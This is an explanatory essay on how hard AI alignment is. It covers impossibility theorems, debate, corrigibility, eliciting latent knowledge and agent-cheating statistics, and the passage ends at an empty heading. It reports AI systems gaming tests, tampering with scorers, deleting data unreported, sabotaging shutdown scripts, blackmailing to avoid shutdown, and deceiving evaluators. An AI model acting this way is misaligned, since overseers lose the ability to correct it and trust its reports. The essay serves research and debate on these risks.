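*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to build checkable systems. Both assume a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and decides whether the output is acceptable.

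- A neural network with a fixed number of layers always stops. If its inputs are L bits long, one can run it on all 2ᴸ of them and show each output to the judge. For inputs of 1,000 bits this would take about 10³⁰¹ runs, so it is possible only in principle.
- The judge can also run alongside the network and replace every unacceptable output with a harmless one. The combined system then passes the judge by construction, at some cost in speed and usefulness.

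The second method needs an extra condition for agents, which run a network in a loop and may never stop. The judge rates single outputs, so it may never rate what the loop as a whole produces. Melo and colleagues therefore want every system to reach a final state within a limited number of steps. They say this makes alignment decidable but does not guarantee it.

Their filter also shows that Rice's theorem has little to do with the difficulty people worry about, which is that nobody knows how to write a reliable judge for human intentions. Anyone who had such a judge could use it as a filter. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no algorithm can certify safety infallibly, completely and tractably all at once. This still permits a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", like Microsoft's tool for device drivers.

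Rice's theorem is almost useless as a hardness signal because it applies to easy problems too. It implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it sorts lists correctly, but programmers routinely write sorting programs and can prove that they work.

### Working out what people want from what they do

A second theorem is about the judge itself. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that an AI system cannot learn what people want from their behaviour alone, even if it knows exactly what a person would do in every situation.

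Someone who eats cake every evening may like cake and be acting sensibly, may prefer to be healthy but have a weak will, or may hate cake and be so confused that they always choose what they like least. To separate these cases, Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Any reward function fits this behaviour, because some planner always turns that function into it.

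Scientists usually deal with this sort of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a person's preferences and planner together, and found that choosing the simplest pair favours absurd explanations over a realistic one. Some absurd explanations are about as short as a description of the behaviour can be. In one, the person has no preferences and a planner that produces the behaviour regardless. In another, the person gets one point for doing whatever they do, and plans perfectly. A realistic account of someone's values and biases is longer than either.

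A more worrying alternative reverses both the planner and the reward function. For every sensible pair (p, R), one can define a reversed planner, −p, which treats any reward function as p treats the negative of that function. The pair (−p, −R) then gives exactly the same behaviour as (p, R) and takes only a few more symbols to describe. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person with certain goals from a person with the opposite goals whose planning is reversed.

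The result on simplicity is partly informal because it holds for "reasonable" programming languages, which have no agreed definition. Designers can also get around this result by building in assumptions about which choices count as mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann recommend. People make such assumptions constantly and often agree on who is being irrational. Developers who train a model on people's ratings also assume that a high rating usually means the rater got what they wanted.

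Writing is also behaviour, so the theorem still applies to a system trained on billions of sentences. Those sentences help only if the system takes most of them roughly at face value, an assumption that seems easy to supply and is mostly right. The theorem proves that alignment needs an assumption that observation can't provide, but it doesn't show how hard it is to find one that is good enough.

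### Agreeing on many objectives

The third result concerns how much communication alignment requires. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation among N agents, some people and some AI systems, about M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each agent has an expectation, on a scale from 0 to 1, of how well the current situation satisfies each objective. The agents exchange messages until, with high probability, every two agents' expectations are within ε of each other on every objective.

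Nayebi proves that even if N agents reason perfectly, have unlimited computing power and never lie, in the worst case they must exchange at least on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits to agree on M objectives. The log(1/ε) factor arises because stating a number to within ε takes about log₂(1/ε) binary digits. The N² factor arises because roughly N²/2 pairs of agents could disagree, and the M factor because the objectives can be unrelated, so settling one doesn't help with the next.

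For realistic numbers, this bound is very small. With ten agents, 100 objectives and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 66,000 bits, ignoring constant factors, or some 8,000 characters of text. The bound becomes prohibitively large only if there are extremely many objectives. If a situation has 100 yes-or-no features and each possible situation has its own objective, the number of objectives, M, is about 10³⁰. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that developers should get people to agree on a short list. But the bound shows that encoding them is intractable only if human values are that numerous and unrelated. If they follow from a few thousand patterns, the number of bits required is modest.

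Nayebi gives much larger figures for agents with limited computing power. For two agents with one objective, shared starting beliefs and a very loose standard of agreement, one formula gives about 10^(10¹³) steps. That is an upper limit for a particular protocol, so agreement may need far fewer steps.

If one situation in a billion is harmful, a million random tests will miss it 99.9% of the time. From this, Nayebi infers that "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, is inevitable somewhere in a large enough space of situations. Nayebi recommends concentrating tests where failure would do the most harm, as engineers in other fields already do.

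All three results fail the same items on the checklist for reading impossibility theorems. They concern the worst case, and a weaker goal would often be good enough. None of them rules out a particular AI system that people have good reason to trust.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

If people can't check an AI system's answer themselves, another AI system might be able to help. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides who won. They hoped it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one. The idea resembles the theorem IP = PSPACE, in which a weak verifier can rely on a powerful prover it doesn't trust. With perfect players, a judge limited to polynomial-time work could in theory get correct answers to every question in PSPACE.

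In a recursive debate, the first system, A, splits its answer into smaller claims. The second, B, picks one it considers false, and A has to defend that claim by splitting it again. This repeats until the remaining claim is small enough for the judge to check directly. The judge sees only one path through a possibly enormous argument, but a single false step should be enough for B to win.

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that debate can fail. In tests with human judges and debaters, they found that a dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that nobody can locate.

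Factoring gives an example. Suppose x is the product of two secret primes of about 1,000 bits each, and A claims that x is prime because it has no factor between 2 and √x. A splits this range in half and claims that neither half contains a factor. A can do this without knowing the factor. B can run a quick test that shows x is composite, so B knows that one of the two claims is false. But to tell which one, B would need to know something about where the factor is, and nobody has a fast way to find that out. B's chance of guessing correctly at every split is about one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If B picks a half without a factor, A's claim about that half is true and A wins.

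The judge can't solve this by accepting B's complaint that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest B could make the same complaint about any long, correct argument.

This works like a barrier. It rules out relying on one family of debate rules for a certain kind of question, but has little bearing on other rules. It is weaker than the barriers around P versus NP because there is no theorem about how often it matters. Here B happens to have a separate test for primes, which the judge could ask for instead. Nobody knows for how many of the questions people will need to ask AI systems a dishonest debater can obscure every answer.

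Five years later, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offered a partial way round the obstacle by no longer requiring B to find the false claim. A splits the answer into claims as before, but B, now called the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. A can then challenge one of these probabilities, and the debate continues with that claim.

Suppose A has split the range for x into 1,000 pieces, one of which contains the factor. B doesn't know which one, so it gives each piece a 99.9% probability of not containing the factor. This is slightly off for every piece, but when the error is hidden from both sides, as it is here, A can't exploit it, because A doesn't know which piece contains the factor either.

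This requires assuming stability, meaning that the conclusion must not depend on tiny differences in the probabilities of the parts. The argument about x is unstable, since the difference between 99.9% and 100% for each piece decides whether x is prime. An honest debater must therefore find an argument that survives small errors, and some true answers may have no such argument. Obfuscation no longer lets a liar win, but it can still prevent an honest system from proving its point.

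### Corrigibility

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In 2015 Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how to make an agent corrigible when it maximises expected utility, where utility is a number that measures how much of its goal the agent has achieved.

Designing rewards for an agent with a shutdown button isn't trivial, even in a simple case. If the agent expects 10 points from continuing its work and 0 from shutting down when someone presses the button, it gains by disabling the button. If the designers raise the reward for shutting down to 20, the agent gains by getting people to press the button, for example by frightening them.

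The paper's main proposal, utility indifference, sets the two exactly equal. The agent first chooses an action a, then people either press the button or don't, and then the agent acts again. Let U_N be its normal utility and U_S the utility of shutting down properly. The agent gets

- U_N if nobody presses the button;
- U_S + θ(a) if somebody does, where θ(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

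Here E[U_N | no press, a] is the average of U_N after action a in the cases where nobody presses. The correction θ(a) makes up the difference between the two averages, so the agent's expected utility is E[U_N | no press, a] whatever the chance of a press, and the agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely.

One of the two remaining flaws is that the formula considers only the cases in which nobody presses the button, which the agent can exploit. Suppose a project will yield either 10 points or 0, with equal chances, for an average of 5. If the agent arranges for someone to press the button whenever the project fails, the only cases without a press are successes, and their average is 10. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to influence when people press the button, even though it is indifferent to how often they do. One can repair this by giving the agent, after each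 press, the points it would have earned in that same situation without one. This brings the average back to 5, but the agent then needs a trustworthy way to work out what would have happened.

The other flaw, which is harder to repair, is that an agent indifferent to the button has no reason to keep it working. The agent will disconnect the button if that saves a little electricity, and it will write a helper program without one if that is slightly easier. Soares and colleagues considered the problem unsolved.

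Later proposals avoid this exact failure by changing what kind of agent the designers build, and each has its own cost.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested in 2016 that the agent should be uncertain about what people want. If an action is worth 10 points to people with probability 60% and −10 otherwise, acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting for a person who will stop the action if it is bad is worth 6, so the agent has a reason to keep the off switch working. This incentive depends on the agent's confidence and the person's judgement. If the agent is 95% sure the action is good and the person decides wrongly one time in five, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 7.5, so an agent that is wrongly confident will bypass the switch.

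The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that agents meeting a few standard conditions of rationality will sometimes give up something of value to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button. One of the conditions is completeness: given any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, in which case a small bonus added to one outcome would make the agent prefer it. Thornley proposes dropping this condition and training agents to have no preference between an early and a late shutdown, even if one comes with a small bonus. Such an agent won't use resources to avoid a shutdown, but it won't use them to keep the button working either. The first experiments, also in 2024, used small grid worlds.

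Nayebi's follow-up on corrigibility gives the agent a short list of safety objectives that take strict priority over its task. They include obeying a shutdown command and keeping the shutdown button accessible, so this agent does have a reason to protect it. Designers must then define those objectives well enough that the agent recognises them in unfamiliar situations.

The proposals from around 2015 all failed because an agent that maximises a single total has a reason to influence everything that affects that total, including people's attempts to correct it. Thornley's theorem makes this precise and, like other barriers, points to the assumption that has to be given up. The later proposals do give up an assumption, which is progress, but nobody has shown that any of them works for a highly capable system.

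It is also unclear how much of this applies to current AI, because developers train language models on text, ratings and tasks rather than writing a utility function into them. But in 2025 the research group Palisade found similar behaviour in OpenAI's model o3, which sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The clearest record of repeated failure comes from a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. The report describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. The system's predictor forecasts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. If a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the predictor would need to represent the theft somewhere in its calculations,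 but the people watching would still see a diamond.

The goal is to train a second part, the reporter, that reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it on cases where they know the answer. At least two very different reporters would do perfectly on those:

- The direct translator finds out what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and says so.
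- The human simulator works out what a person looking at the cameras would believe, and says that.

They differ only when people would be fooled, and in those cases people can't supply correct answers for training. The report goes through many strategies for making training favour the translator. For each, it looks for a conceivable situation in which the strategy would still produce a simulator. Three examples:

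| Strategy | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Choose the simplest reporter that fits | The predictor's concepts are so unlike ours that translating them takes more code than simulating a person |
| Choose the fastest reporter that fits | Translating takes more computing than simulating a person |
| Give people AI assistants so that they can judge harder cases | Some thefts fool people with assistants too, and the reporter simulates those people |

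The center then offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals in early 2022 and paid out $274,000, but no proposal solved the problem.

This looks like convergent failure, and the obstacle seems to come from the problem itself, because the training data fit both reporters. But the failures are weaker evidence of hardness than the number of proposals suggests. A strategy had to work in the worst case, so it counted as broken as soon as somebody could describe a plausible world in which it fails. Most engineering methods would fail that test. The entrants had also all read the same report and worked within its framework, so their attempts were far from independent.

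Experiments on real models have gone better than the worst case. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. They then trained simple classifiers to read the correct answer from the models' internal calculations. On questions harder than those used to train the classifiers, the best method recovered 75% of the accuracy gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. But the researchers knew the true answers and had trained the models to give false ones, so the experiment doesn't test the most important case, where people can't tell that anything is wrong.

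### How often agents cheat

Today's AI agents show a simpler version of the same difficulty. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan started a public record of its safety tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, as the average share of runs over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store, deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives results for most of the range:

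| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Agents from every developer tested cheated on something. The developers all train their models in broadly the same way, by rewarding them for results that an automatic check or a rater approves, so the shared failure is weaker evidence of a deep obstacle than it would be if their methods differed.

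The spread between models favours the view that this is an engineering fault that developers can reduce. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and the difference is probably not chance, because the estimated range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. An insurmountable obstacle would be unlikely to produce an eightyfold difference between models of about the same date. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private, so developers can't have trained directly on them.

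The low figures are less reliable than the high ones. According to Faisal, the test repeats each variant of a scenario five times. If every scenario had only one variant, each model would have 125 runs, and a figure of 0.8% would reflect a single run.

Other experiments show that how often a model cheats depends heavily on the circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a different problem with no cheats in view, compared with 32% of agents that had not. A low rate of cheating by single agents may therefore be a poor guide to how often the same model would cheat in a team of hundreds.

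Telling agents not to cheat also has limited effect. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models cybersecurity puzzles with and without instructions against cheating. The strictest instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. The remaining cheating shifted from looking up solutions online toward probing the test's own computers.

The UK's AI Security Institute uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations, and treats the resulting figures as lower limits because the monitor may miss some cases. A fall in the measured rate could mean that agents are cheating less, or that they are cheating in ways the monitor doesn't recognise. For current agents on well-understood tasks, the first explanation is much more likely, because people can read through the runs and check. As tasks get harder to check, it becomes harder to be sure which explanation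 is right, as in the diamond problem.

### Two readings of the record

On one reading, these signals mean little because the field is young and small and its goal is loosely specified. Most of the work described here is from after 2015. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, fewer than the mathematicians at a few large universities. The goal, "what developers and users intend", is not a precise statement like P ≠ NP, so researchers have to choose a precise version before they can prove anything. As a result, several of the theorems concern versions that nobody needs to solve, such as checking every possible program.

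The weakness of the impossibility theorems is no reason for confidence that alignment is easy. A barrier theorem shows that a set of existing methods can't solve a problem, and a young field has few methods for such a theorem to cover, as circuit complexity did in 1973.

On the other reading, one obstacle has already appeared in several places. People can't tell from the evidence available to them whether they have the system they want or one that only looks like it. A person's behaviour is consistent with both their real goals and the exact opposite goals. The answers used in training are consistent with both an honest reporter and one that tells people what they would believe anyway. A judge can't tell a sound argument from one whose error is well hidden, and a program that checks results may give full marks to an agent that has tampered with it. Corrigibility is the exception, because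 its difficulty comes from the agent's incentives and would remain even if people could see everything.

That pattern deserves more weight than any of the theorems, but less than four independent discoveries would. The same few people did much of the work. Christiano, for example, helped write the debate proposal, the post on obfuscated arguments and the report on latent knowledge. They may have been looking for this obstacle by the time they found it again. With the invented figures used earlier for failed attempts, four independent failures would raise the chance that a problem is hard from 10% to 30%, while four versions of one failure would raise it only to 13%. The alignment record belongs somewhere between these two cases, and the theoretical work is probably closer to the second. The cheating agents are the most independent evidence, because nobody built them to illustrate the theory,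 but they are also where developers have made the most measurable progress.

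## Would a very hard alignment problem look hard in time?

Everything researchers know about alignment comes from AI systems that people can still inspect, retrain and switch off. Mathematicians have had half a century to find out how hard P versus NP is, and the wait has done no harm. If alignment is very hard, people need to know before someone builds a system they can no longer correct. Researchers disagree about whether the difficulty would become clear in time.

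### Positions on how hard it is

In June 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, posted a graph that compared the difficulty of making AI safe with that of other projects. Its scale runs from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP in between. Olah drew three curves for different views of how hard AI safety is, and Anthropic's was broad. He explained that year that the company's staff, taken together, assigned probability almost evenly across the whole range because they had so little evidence.

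The graph illustrated an idea from Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which divides the range into three scenarios:

- Optimistic: existing methods, such as training models on people's ratings, are already largely enough.
- Intermediate: a catastrophe is plausible, but a large and focused research effort can prevent it.
- Pessimistic: nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

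Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, and that the signs might be "sudden and hard to spot". Olah gave the same warning. Anthropic therefore wants developers to assume they may be in a pessimistic scenario until they have sufficient evidence that they are not.

The document also names the failure of safety methods as a key sign of the pessimistic scenario. That fits badly with the warning, because if the methods seem to work until it is too late, their failure can't serve as a sign. Anthropic's answer is to research both how to make systems safer and how to measure how safe they are.

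### Ten levels of difficulty

Martin (2023), in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, turned Olah's comparisons into a more exact scale. Each level names the method that would be enough to align AI powerful enough to transform the world, and the levels differ in what developers can learn from checking:

| Level | What would be enough | What checking can show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, with no special effort | Ordinary tests are reliable |
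| 2 | Careful training on human ratings | Tests are reliable if they include unusual cases |
| 3 | Adding ratings by AI systems that follow written principles | The same, with AI supplying more of the unusual cases |
| 4 | AI systems that help people judge work they can't judge alone | People without help can't tell good systems from bad ones |
| 5 | Better supervision methods that AI systems help to invent | The same, and existing kinds of help aren't enough |
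| 6 | Supervision that includes reading a system's internal calculations | Even perfect checks of behaviour aren't enough |
| 7 | Contained experiments on potentially catastrophic systems | Systems also defeat checks of their internals, but experiments still teach something |
| 8 | Theory that researchers work out in advance | Experiments are useless or too dangerous |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning, the basis of today's AI | No deep-learning system would deserve to pass |
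| 10 | Nothing | No system would deserve to pass |

The scale has two turning points. Above level 3, Martin assumes that a system good enough to get perfect marks from people has probably learned to tell them what they would believe, like the human simulator in the diamond problem. Above level 7, he assumes that capabilities jump so suddenly that methods developed on weaker systems stop working.

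A follow-up article, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, illustrates level 4 with an imaginary assistant called Helper. Helper has learned that false answers lead to bad ratings, so it answers accurately whenever people can check and gets excellent scores for truthfulness. Then someone asks whether a new economic policy will raise the budget deficit, which no human expert can work out. The true answer is "yes", but the person would rather hear "no", so Helper says "no", which nobody could have predicted from its earlier scores.

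According to the follow-up, high benchmark scores are good evidence of alignment at the low levels. At the high levels, even long, realistic simulations combined with checks of a system's internals may give false confidence. Progress can also be illusory there, because each improvement works on weak systems but none works on powerful ones. The article predicts, from judgement rather than measurement, that checking will take exponentially more effort further up the scale.

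The scale combines how much effort alignment takes with how well people can see whether they have succeeded, and the two can vary separately. Martin admits that reading a system's internals could turn out to be easier than the supervision methods ranked below it. The projects on Olah's scale also show that a problem can take great effort even when people can see how they are doing. Apollo's engineers could test rockets without a crew and see them fail, and P versus NP had its first barrier theorem within four years of being posed. If alignment is hard in the same way as those projects, there should be plenty of warning.

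### Why the hardness might stay hidden

Developers can observe a system only in situations where misbehaviour would do limited harm. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls the other situations "dangerous inputs", where an AI system could succeed in acting against people's wishes. Good behaviour has to carry over from safe inputs to dangerous ones, a step that *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* calls the "distributional leap". Nobody can check this directly without risking serious harm.

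A capable system may also behave well because it is being tested. If it has a goal that its developers would remove, good behaviour during testing helps it keep that goal, so systems with good and bad goals would act alike in tests. Paul Christiano, now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in a November 2026 lecture that AI systems can become aware of being tested. He added that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

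Finally, developers may not get another attempt after the decisive failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that they must succeed on their first serious attempt to align an AI system capable of killing everyone, since failure would leave nobody to try again. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair once it is far away. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program supplied figures in pound-force seconds and another read them as newton seconds, a mistake that would have been easy to correct before the launch.

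John Wentworth argued more generally in 2022 that people can usually fix problems if they can see them and try again, so if AI goes badly wrong, something probably kept people from seeing the problem or trying again. A deceptive system would do that, but so would a fault that nobody thought to look for.

None of this requires alignment to take much effort. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* points out that Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle in 1769 without brakes, which no earlier steam machine had needed, and allegedly crashed it into a wall. Brakes aren't especially hard to invent, but an inventor who dies in the first crash can't add them. An alignment problem of this kind would look easy and take little effort to solve, but people could still fail to solve it.

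Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AI systems to end up with motives alien to people. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, replies that a system with alien motives can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter, which are the dangerous situations it actually meets rather than every conceivable one. This is a weaker requirement, but the argument doesn't provide a safe way to test whether a system meets it.

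The case for hidden hardness is weakest at the transition to skilled deception. Systems that deceive badly should come before systems that deceive well, and developers should catch the early ones trying. The hardness stays hidden only if this early stage is very short, or if developers remove the visible failures without removing their cause.

### The case for early warning

In *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from around the start of 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment research, Jan Leike, argues that the clumsy stage has already come and that developers have handled it well. In early 2025, the first models trained heavily by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) worried him enough that he wrote an internal memo. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often tampered with the tests for its code, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most models would blackmail people in staged scenarios to avoid being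 switched off.

He says the memo "didn't age well". Anthropic measures alignment by having one AI system try to provoke a model into misbehaving while another judges the result. By this measure, Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Simple remedies were enough for the staged blackmail and similar behaviour. The team added some example answers and practice tasks, along with artificial data for the system that assigns rewards. The rate fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and was still that low when he wrote.

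One of his observations helps test whether models behave well only when they think they are being tested. Anthropic found that one set of training data had made Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice tests, and removed that data. The model then became both less aware of tests and less misaligned. If it had been behaving well only for the testers, it should have behaved worse once it recognised fewer tests. This is good evidence about Opus 4.5, though it relies on imperfect methods for estimating what a model has noticed.

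Leike concedes that all this was alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models produced. He also reports little progress on supervising hard tasks without clear right answers, despite much work in 2025. But he thinks researchers don't have to align superintelligence themselves if they have a model that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. In his view, they can check its work because it is in their own field.

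A reader of the essay objected that science corrects itself because different people make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of the research, they will share their errors of judgement, and no independent group will notice them. Five attempts on a problem by these copies would be like five attempts that use the same method, rather than five independent ones.

By the end of 2026, AI output in mathematics had begun to fail Leike's condition that people can understand it. Lean could still confirm the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although no complete version of the proof existed for human readers. Alignment has no equivalent of Lean, because nobody can state "does what its users intend" in a form that a program can check.

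### A position in between

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic, agrees with Leike about current models and considers most of them pretty well aligned. If alignment only meant removing faults that developers can easily detect, he would place it between trivial and the steam engine on Olah's scale. But he thinks alignment could still be as hard as Apollo, and possibly close to P versus NP, because the things that would make it hard haven't happened yet.

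One of these is having to supervise systems smarter than their supervisors. In late 2025, people could still judge a model's work by reading it, even if that took a long time. The other is making sure that models behave well for the right reasons. In early 2024 Hubinger had listed three ways this could go catastrophically wrong, with a probability for each, and he reviewed them almost two years later:

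| What might produce a misaligned system | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on text alone | 5–10% | Now 1–5%, since such training has kept producing predictors without goals of their own |
| Rewards that bring out a bad character among the many a model can imitate | 10–15% | This has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Long training on tasks such as running a company, which reward gaining resources and power | 20–25% | Developers have done little such training |

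The list is useful because Hubinger wrote it before the evidence came in. That evidence reduced one of his worries, as it should if he is judging fairly. His largest worry remained almost untested, so two years of good results provided little evidence about it.

The two Anthropic researchers disagree less than their essay titles suggest. They agree that developers can manage today's failures and that the hard part is still to come. They differ on how much success with the easy part should raise confidence about the rest. Hubinger reports that models which try to hide their misalignment are still bad at it but are getting better at recognising tests. If so, there is a stage when models hide misalignment badly, but it will end.

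### What a passed test is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows why people can look at the same test results and disagree. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a model has a 90% chance of passing a test if alignment is easy and an 80% chance if alignment is hard. Out of 200 cases, 100 are easy and produce 90 passes, and 100 are hard and produce 80. After a pass, the chance that alignment is hard is 80 out of 170, or 47%. After a failure, it is 20 out of 30, or 67%.

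A pass therefore changes very little, and it takes about six passes to cancel one failure. If the tests are independent, the passes do add up, and ten of them in a row reduce the chance of "hard" to 24%. But tests of one model are rarely independent, and the table shows two ways in which they might be linked:

| Result | Independent tests | All tests check the same thing | Some systems recognise every test |
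|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Ten passes | 24% | 47% | 59% |
| Nine passes and one failure | 41% | Can't happen | 5% |

If all ten tests check the same thing, nine of them add no information. The last column assumes that in half of the hard cases the system recognises and passes every test, and in the other half it passes each test with probability 0.6. The average is still 0.8, so a single pass is as strong as evidence as before. But a perfect record now raises the chance that alignment is hard, because honest systems occasionally make mistakes. One visible failure is very reassuring, since a system that recognises every test would not have failed.

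This last result assumes that such systems never slip, but it still shows what the two sides disagree about. Someone who thinks tests are roughly independent should welcome a long run of passes and worry about failures, while someone who mainly fears systems that see through the tests should worry about the passes and welcome failures. Nobody can consistently treat both results as bad news, because the possible updated probabilities, weighted by their chances, must average to the starting probability. In the first example, there is an 85% chance of a pass, which leads to 47%, and a 15% chance of a failure, which leads to 67%, and these average to the original 50%.

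Retraining after a failed test weakens the evidence further. Suppose developers retrain a model that fails and test it once more, and the model has the same odds of passing as before. The chance of passing at least one test is then 0.99 in the easy case and 0.96 in the hard case, so a pass leaves the probability of the hard case at 49%.

### The shelved model

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to release it in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model did badly in the company's alignment tests (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It was more prone than its predecessors to deceive and to overstep the limits of its tasks.

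People who expect early warning see this as how things should work. The tests revealed the fault before the public got the model, and the company cancelled a release because of it. By early December the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's public tests.

Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. People who expect hidden hardness can point out that this more capable model was also more deceptive, even though OpenAI had had more time to develop its safety training. They can add that GPT-6.2's good scores don't show whether OpenAI removed the cause of the deception or only the symptoms that its tests detect.

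The failure is some evidence that alignment is hard, since it suggests that earlier fixes did not fully carry over to a stronger model. It is also evidence that a leading model could not yet hide such faults from its developers in autumn 2026. The later success supports the optimists less than the failure supports the pessimists, for the same reason that a pass after retraining is weak evidence. But none of this is strong evidence about systems far more capable than either model.

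A warning also has to lead to action. Jackson credits OpenAI for its decision but objects to a private company making it. If a competitor had found the same fault and released its model anyway, the same test results would have been much less useful.

### Christiano's warning

Christiano opened the AI Safety Foundation's Hinton Lectures (2026) in Toronto on 9 November by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and no person could stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He also said that recent months had looked roughly as one might expect shortly before something very bad happened.

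A week later, he said in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board.

Christiano's warning matters here partly because he helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings and worked on both debate and latent knowledge. But much of the evidence he cites concerns speed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month, and to an estimate by the evaluator METR that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. This evidence shows that there may be less time for alignment, not that alignment takes more effort than people thought. Leike's team made its main improvements in about six months.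 If capabilities now advance twice as fast, the same work would have to take three months to keep up.

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes Christiano's main concern, which is that training rewards models for high scores, not for really helping people. He gave the example of a Claude agent in a British government test that lied to people who stood in its way and tried to hide what it had done. The testers noticed, so the case supports the idea that a hard alignment problem would give early warning. It also shows that a current model will sometimes deceive people to finish a task, though no one trained it to.

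In the interview with Patel, Christiano expected better grading to help for the next few generations of models. He thought that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The combined odds could be better if the approaches fail for different reasons. Four independent approaches with a 40% chance each would give an 87% chance that at least one works. If they all depend on the same assumption, the chance stays at 40%. People would also have to know which one had worked, and Christiano doubts that present methods of assessing risk are mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong.

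### Observations that would separate the scenarios

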